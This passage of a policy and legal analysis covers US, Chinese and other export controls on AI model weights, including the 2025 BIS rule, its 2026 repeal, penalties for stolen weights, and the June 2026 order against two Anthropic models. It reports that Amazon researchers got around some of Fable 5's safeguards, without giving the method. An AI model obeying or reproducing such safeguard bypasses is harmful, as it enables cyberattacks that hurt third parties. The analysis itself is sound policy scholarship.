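3. The encryption meets a US federal standard, known as FIPS 140, or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

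The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a company can keep an encrypted backup in a foreign data centre without exporting its contents. Anyone who hands over a key, knowing that this will release the data, needs the same permission as for the data itself, so sending the file and the key separately does not avoid a licence requirement.

### Which models ECCN 4E091 covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters were any values learned in training, so the entry covered weights but not the code that runs them. The count included operations from pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not from collecting and preparing the data.

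BIS counted operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per weight for each training token. A model with one trillion active weights would therefore not have needed a licence after training on ten trillion tokens, but would have needed one after 17 trillion, when it would have reached 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data and, if the other model was closed, the operations that trained it. This brought some distilled models into the category. For example, a student trained with 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on the unpublished answers of a closed teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶, would have counted as a model of more than 3.1 × 10²⁶. Without this clause, a company could have exported much of a controlled model's ability in a small student model.

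The 2025 rule exempted published weights, however much computing power had been used to train them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time. It judged that open weights did more good than harm for the moment, because small companies and independent safety researchers could use them.

A company could also fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, probably by mistake, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.

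Another exemption was meant for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. But the legal text compared training operations rather than the models' abilities. Officials were to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods, and closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt.

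This could give odd results. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt even if its developer's secret techniques had made it better than any open model, while a poorly trained closed model that used 4 × 10²⁶ needed a licence even if it was worse. Better open models would have raised the estimate over time. BIS added that the figure should not go down, to give exporters certainty.

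### Licences and exceptions

Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, including close allies. BIS made the requirement worldwide because a thief or an unreliable customer in a friendly country could immediately pass the weights on.

The country still made a great difference to the outcome. The rule listed the United States and 18 other places that BIS considered low-risk:

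- In Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan

Under the rule's binding text, BIS would presume denial only for companies with headquarters outside these places, meaning it would refuse their applications unless given a strong reason not to. The rule's introduction was inconsistent, because in one passage BIS applied this presumption to every application for weights, and in another it said it would presume approval for the listed places.

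An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization allowed many exports to companies from the listed places without an individual licence. These companies could receive weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if they stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. For example, an American company could have kept a copy in a secure data centre in India to serve local customers, but an Indian company using the same data centre would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one.

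The rule also eased the burden of deemed exports. Regular, permanent employees of companies from the listed places could work with the weights without a licence, whatever their nationality, so a Chinese citizen employed by an American AI company in California could continue to do so. The licence requirement therefore did little about insiders, and BIS relied on security conditions for copies stored abroad.

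### Security conditions for storage abroad

A company that used the exception had to meet strict US government standards for computer security and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The rooms at the core of the data centre could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all times, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. The company had to vet everyone who entered unescorted, and could not give unescorted access to former employees of the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. It also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

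The weights also had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, which ruled out ordinary shared cloud servers. The company had to review every interface to the weights and limit each one to the data rate it needed for its proper function. If that rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second.

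BIS abandoned the rule before the January 2026 deadline for companies to meet its security conditions. Those conditions would have covered only some copies of model weights, because the rule set no general security standard for weights that an American company stored in the United States.

### Foreign-made weights and the warning to cloud providers

The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to foreign goods made with American technology. Weights above the threshold became subject to the EAR if a foreign data centre had produced them on advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. Most leading AI chips were, because their makers depend on American designs and tools.

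A French company that trained a frontier model in France on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed US permission, or an exception, to send the weights to a customer in India. BIS argued that a model's danger does not depend on where it was trained. Foreign governments might reasonably object that the rule gave the United States a veto over what their companies did with their own research.

BIS also warned companies that rent out computing power about training models above the threshold for customers whose parent companies were based outside the listed places, then handing over the weights. Even if the customer was an American subsidiary, BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights would go to the foreign parent. The provider was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the warning might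 have aided an illegal export.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS expected models above the threshold to make it much easier to develop biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and plan military operations. It argued that weights should be controlled because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. A hostile government might copy a model's architecture and code, but it could not train equivalent weights without thousands of advanced chips, which other parts of the rule restricted. BIS also stressed that a theft of weights cannot be undone.

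BIS also wanted to slow the spread of new models, so that officials could understand the risks of each generation and find ways to reduce them before it reached the rest of the world. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already in use worldwide.

Training operations are easy to count but are an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and BIS promised to consider better ones. The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about a seventh as many, and the new model would have needed no licence.

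The licence requirement did even less to prevent theft itself, because someone stealing weights would not apply for a licence. It could give prosecutors an extra charge after a theft and stop a company from sending weights to a badly protected site. The second effect was more useful, but BIS could have required good security abroad without requiring a licence for every country.

Most of the political opposition concerned the limits on chips. The rule capped advanced chip purchases by many countries, including some US allies that were not on BIS's list. American chip and cloud companies expected to lose sales, and foreign governments disliked their second-rank status. The provisions on weights were part of the same rule, so they were repealed with it.

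### Is publishing weights free speech?

American courts have considered whether the government may require a licence to publish computer code. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software much like a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to put his encryption code online, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The court withdrew that judgment to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

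Supporters of open models can make a similar argument about weights. Developers publish weights, often with a research paper, so that others can study and improve them. A licence requirement would let officials decide in advance which research the public may see.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, though. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but a training program produces the weights, and nobody can read them as a statement. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. A government seeking to restrict open weights would probably rely on the same reasoning.

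The 2025 rule avoided this dispute by exempting published weights. A company that sends a secret file to its own foreign data centre is not addressing the public, and neither is an employee who sells the file to a foreign buyer, so the free-speech argument is weak against the control BIS adopted. It would be much stronger against a ban on publishing open weights. The exemption for publication already excludes some encryption software and computer files for making guns, which remain subject to the EAR even when they are online.

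### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

The announcement did not itself change the regulations, so ECCN 4E091 and its worldwide licence requirement stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, even though BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that companies were also unsure about the parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance.

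The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated there that it had never enforced the 2025 rule. The repealed parts include ECCN 4E091 and the exception for low-risk countries, but Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept a few parts that concern chips. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS may still change it in response to public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

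BIS did not replace the control on weights. Its new restrictions cover computing power and affect weights only indirectly, by limiting the chips available to run them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

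For someone who has stolen a model and wants to use it on a small scale, 760 H100s are plenty. A model as large as Kimi K3 fills 35 of them, so 760 could hold about 20 copies at most. A Chinese company could rent that many abroad without triggering the new control. The limit would hinder training a new frontier model or serving millions of users.

### What still covers weights

Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR if they are in the United States or are American weights held abroad. Without ECCN 4E091, a general-purpose model most likely falls into EAR99. A model specially built for hacking might still fit one of the older entries for cyberattack tools. An exporter needs a licence for EAR99 weights in the following situations.

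**Embargoed countries.** The United States bars nearly all exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a threat. For most of them, an exporter needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR. BIS added Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, in January 2025. A separate rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

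An exporter needs a licence for any item that it knows the recipient will use for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missiles.

**Military and military-intelligence uses.** The rule on military uses has covered all items bound for Russia and Belarus, but only a list of items for China, which does not include EAR99 technology. The rule on military intelligence applies to any item, for China as well. It targets the intelligence branches of armed forces, so it does not automatically cover a civilian spy agency.

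BIS can send a company an **is-informed letter**, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports because of the risk of a forbidden use. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. BIS used such letters to restrict Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, before it had written a general rule. The government used one against Anthropic in June 2026.

All but the last of these depend on where the weights are going, who will get them or what the exporter knows. The 2025 rule was based on the model itself, so it applied even when the exporter did not know the buyer's plans. Under the current rules, a careful middleman with no visible military connection is much harder to catch.

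### An employee carries the weights abroad

Suppose an engineer at an American company copies a closed model onto a drive without permission and boards a flight. The company trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and no open-weight model comes close to it.

Under the 2025 rule as written, the engineer needed a licence for any destination, even if nobody else ever saw the drive. The exception for low-risk countries would not have applied, because it covered only qualifying companies with secure facilities. BIS would have had a clear case of an export violation as soon as the drive left the country.

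Taking the drive abroad is still an export today, but it may be a perfectly legal one under the EAR. The answer now depends on the recipient:

| Who receives the weights | 2025 rule, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own secure data centre in France, on an authorised trip | No individual licence, under the exception | No licence |
| A private Chinese company that is not on the Entity List | Licence, with denial presumed | Usually no licence |
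| Z.AI, or another company on the Entity List | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence |
| A Chinese military-intelligence unit | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence |
| Anyone in North Korea | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence |

The second row shows the main gap left by the repeal. If the engineer sells the model to an unlisted Chinese start-up and knows of no forbidden use, the sale is probably not an export offence. Prosecutors would have to rely on the laws against theft and economic espionage, which do not depend on a licence requirement. An is-informed letter could close the gap for a particular model, but BIS addresses such letters to the company, and it is less certain that one binds an employee who has never seen it.

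Encryption might change when the violation happens. If the engineer's drive meets the four conditions for encrypted data, carrying it out of the country is not yet an export. Giving a buyer the key releases the weights, and the engineer needs a licence to hand over the key if the buyer needs one to receive the weights.

### Who is liable, and the penalties

The engineer is the exporter in this case and is liable for any export violation. An outside thief who copies the weights to a server abroad is also liable, although the United States may never be able to arrest a hacker who works for a foreign state. Buyers and couriers can be liable too, because the EAR forbid anyone to buy, store, transport or use an item they know was exported illegally. The EAR also cover anyone who helps or attempts a violation, or conspires to commit one.

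The company that lost the weights has normally not broken export law, since it neither sent the file nor allowed anyone to take it. It would be liable if it had sent the weights itself without a required licence, or if the engineer had acted on its behalf. Under the 2025 rule, a company that used the exception for low-risk countries without meeting its security conditions would have broken export law even if nobody stole anything. Now that the exception is gone, weak security around weights is no longer an export violation in itself.

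The penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million each. BIS can also impose civil penalties without a criminal trial or proof of intent. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (the figure set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar offenders from taking part in American exports, which could cripple a technology company.

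The maximum civil penalty for stolen weights would depend heavily on how BIS valued the transaction. If BIS used a training cost of $200 million, the maximum would be $400 million. If it used the price that the engineer got for the drive, say $2 million, the maximum would be $4 million. BIS has imposed penalties on the larger scale before. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. An individual engineer could not pay such a sum, so for insiders the prison term is the more serious threat.

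## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June. Nobody had stolen any weights, and most of the people affected had only used the models over the internet. Commerce treated that use as an export of the model, which would put it under the same law as carrying the weights out on a drive.

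### The letter and the shutdown

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

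A person close to Anthropic told reporters that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, says Britain reviewed the model too.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence to send either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm that represented a customer suing over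 the order.

Lutnick's letter formally imposed only a licence requirement, but it had the effect of a ban as soon as it arrived because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no licences.

### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed about a day later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

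According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, claimed that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks also said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

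Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company complained that Lutnick had not explained the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said Fable 5 had identified a few minor, previously known software weaknesses that other public models could also find. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

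Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to the claim that this finding was dangerous. It is a less complete answer to the worry that a failed safeguard might expose more of Mythos 5's capabilities, although Anthropic says the technique gave no such access. Commerce has published neither Amazon's report nor its own assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

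People also suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures and does not establish why Commerce acted.

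### How Commerce lifted the restrictions

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Treating the two models differently made some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using them, because they could name only the users of Mythos 5.

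Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, his third letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic said it planned to give government testers early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also planned to report significant safeguard failures quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. The company was already doing some of this work.

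Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why Commerce needed to withdraw the model.

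Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act's examples of interim controls include notifying a person that a licence is required, so Commerce did not have to write a general rule first. Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert cited by the Miami Herald.

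However, the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public notice. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, what evidence he had, and what would persuade him to lift the order.

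The second ground was the rule on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities supports such a concern. But Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world, including civilians in countries such as Canada, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule so broadly.

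Neither legal ground fits the whole order well. The power over emerging technology is not limited to particular countries, but it requires a process that Commerce apparently skipped. The military-intelligence rule does not require that process, but it applies only to particular countries.

### The model as the controlled item

Mayer Brown identified two new steps in the order, one of which was to treat an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

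The distinction has practical consequences. Weights are a file, and it is fairly clear when one person has given a file to another. "Model" can also mean the running service or what the service can do. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which items he had in mind. The definition lists "models" among its examples, but that word has been there since at least 1996, before anyone could have meant a system like Fable 5.

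A narrower control, the January 2025 entry for closed weights (ECCN 4E091), was still in the regulations that June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as already rescinded, but BIS had only promised not to enforce it, and Commerce could in principle have gone back on that promise. Enforcing the entry would still not have restricted ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

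### Remote use as an export

The other new step was treating access over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of software on remote servers, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

For a foreign person inside the United States, the dispute is over what counts as a "release" under the deemed export rule. BIS said in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release technology, nor does the mere possibility of access to it. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. Anthropic's engineers are in a different position if they can open the weight file.

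Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into release, because a user who collects enough answers can train another model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The essay argues that if this laborious reconstruction does not count as release, distillation should not either.

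The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary user, whose few hundred questions could not train a useful copy. It is less persuasive for a company that collects billions of tokens, as US agencies later accused Chinese firms of doing. Even then, the company never receives the weights, so a court would have to interpret "release" very broadly.

Congress was already considering the gap. In December 2025, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled American technology over a network. They said the 2018 Act did not explicitly address such use (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*).

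Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The three advisory opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS itself read the rules.

In its November 2026 rule on remote computing, BIS avoided the question of whether a customer who logs in from Shanghai is importing something. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule controls the supply of chips to data centres, so the controlled export is still the hardware.

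### The best case for the order

A defender of the order can argue that someone who wants to break into a power company needs working attack code, and can use it whether it came from stolen weights or from an answer on a website. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that such an answer might be "technology" under the EAR if it supplied information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyberattack tool. Sending it to a foreign user would then be an export in the ordinary sense.

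The worldwide scope is easier to defend on practical grounds. A spy can use a Canadian address or pay an intermediary in Singapore, so a rule that excluded only Chinese users would be easy to evade. BIS had used similar reasoning in 2025 when it required a licence to send weights even to allies. If the danger was real, Commerce also could not wait months for public comments while the model stayed online.

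These arguments would support a short suspension if Fable 5's safeguards had failed to keep dangerous answers from users, which the two sides disputed. The arguments also do not fit the letter well, because Lutnick restricted the models rather than a class of answers and did not name any controlled tool that the answers would help to build.

Commerce's legal authority is clearest over foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving them the file probably counts as releasing technology. But Rozenshtein notes that excluding them could remove some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

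### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and did not challenge the order in court before Commerce lifted it, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The start-up, which makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

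Legion argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act shields most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies, so a challenger is more likely to succeed by showing that officials acted outside the law than by showing that they acted unreasonably. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

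Legion also cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions, which does not allow the president to block the exchange of "informational materials". This argument would matter more if the government had relied on that law, but the two grounds known from Lutnick's letter come from the 2018 Act and its regulations.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court decided whether remote use of a model is an export. A future order could also go without a ruling if Commerce lifts it within a few weeks.

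### Reaction among allies

The shutdown also cut off US allies, some of which had been using the models for cyber defence, as Axios reported. Anthropic said that the organisations approved under the first exemption, on 26 June, were American. Four days later, it was still discussing with the government how to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners.

The order strengthened interest in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Hsiao (2026) reported on this within days in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) warned foreign businesses that they might lose American models their operations depended on. Rasser thinks allies were already looking for ways around the United States because its export decisions had become unpredictable, and that each sudden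 shutdown makes Chinese models more attractive.

A ministry that wants a model nobody can switch off from abroad needs its own copy of the weights. It can download an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. An order meant to keep American AI capabilities away from China could help Chinese developers win customers.

### Nationality as a test

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, which online services seldom need to do. To keep serving Americans at home, it would have had to check each user's location and citizenship, because the order covered a French student in Boston as well as exports to any destination abroad, apparently including an American's use of the model in Paris. It would also have had to check permanent residence and asylum status.

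A business customer, such as a bank in New York, may have one contract with Anthropic that covers thousands of employees, whose nationalities only the bank knows. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Keeping records of nationality would cost money and give a company more personal data to protect.

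Nationality is also a rough guide to risk. The order would have let an American employee paid by a foreign spy keep working with the weights while locking out a trusted British colleague. Commerce moved away from the nationality test in its second letter, which let approved organisations include their foreign staff. The 2025 rule had similarly let companies from low-risk countries employ people of any nationality. Vetting individuals and limiting who can open the weight file protects a company with international staff better than sorting people by passport does. A government may still want to exclude citizens whom a hostile state can pressure through their families.

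### Whether a repeatable process followed

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. It gave agencies until 1 August to develop secret tests of cyber ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, which made the letter to Anthropic more surprising.

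Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicted that companies might come to feel obliged to take part. An early sign of this came on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards "a repeatable process for future model releases".

The White House introduced its review framework in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The executive order requires the framework to protect submitted models against cyberattack and insiders, which is sensible because outside testing can create new ways for a model to leak.

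A repeatable process for testing models did follow, but it does not settle when the government may withdraw one. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release, and the dispute began with something Amazon found afterwards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started work on a common scale for judging such findings. Their draft criteria are how much ability a weakness gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June, but it would not bind Commerce.

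Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review models before release and check urgent claims within 72 hours. The agency could order a repair or limit access before resorting to a shutdown, and would have to justify any emergency order in writing within 30 days. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) also calls for legislation. Mayer Brown suggested a smaller step that BIS could take by itself. It could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know which models needed a licence. BIS's November rule contained no such criteria.

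## Export rules in China, the EU and the UK, and international agreements

In October 2026, China proposed adding the largest AI models to its export control list. A month later, the United States removed model weights from its own list. The European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom don't list weights, and neither does the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country agreement from which both take most of their export lists. No treaty requires a state to guard powerful models or to tell other states when one goes missing.

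### How China's catalogue works

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. An exporter of a restricted technology must get a letter of intent from the provincial commerce department before starting serious negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing the contract, the exporter applies for the licence, and the contract has no effect until the department grants it. Companies can export technology outside the catalogue without a licence, but they must register the contract.

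The catalogue applies to technology that leaves China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so it covers licensing deals as well as sales. The Export Control Law of 2020 separately governs military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The law also covers transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

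In August 2020 the ministries added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content by analysing each user's data. At the time, the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the US business of its video app, TikTok. After the change, ByteDance needed the Chinese government's approval to include the recommendation algorithm in a sale. When the two governments reached an outline deal in September 2025, Chinese officials spoke of licensing the algorithm and said they would review the export under Chinese law. A new joint venture took over TikTok's US business in January 2026.

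### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, the ministries proposed a much larger set of AI entries in the commerce ministry (MOFCOM)'s Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

China's list of technologies prohibited from export includes AI agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The list also includes technology for generating malicious code with AI. AI tools that help people find software weaknesses are on the restricted list.

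Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts general-purpose models with more than two trillion parameters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that performance rankings count too. Officials can check a model's size from the file itself, whereas the number of training operations, which BIS used as its threshold, appears only in the developer's records. But size is no better as a measure of danger, because a developer could distil a three-trillion-parameter model into one with 1.9 trillion and keep most of its abilities.

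Under China's rules, a company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not if it lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface. BIS drew the same distinction before June 2026. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained China's position in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers reposted by ifeng. A company that installs the model in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the company applies.

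The ministry said that it wanted to keep attack tools away from "non-state actors" and malicious groups, and that the revision did not target any country. Commercial motives are also visible. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, said the catalogue would help stop China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

### What the draft means for open weights

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI) in July about stricter limits on transfers abroad. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the strictest option would have let a stolen copy of a closed model keep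 its advantage over open-weight models for longer.

The October draft is milder. It exempts technology that is already public, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, despite that model's 2.8 trillion weights. Developers who publish a restricted model in future can get an automatic licence, whereas the US rule of 2025 required no licence for published weights. China's approach places little burden on developers for now, but officials would learn of each release beforehand and could later make the licence harder to get.

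Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an interim rule already in force requires exporters to register and report the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, so the interim rule has not stopped leading Chinese companies from releasing open models.

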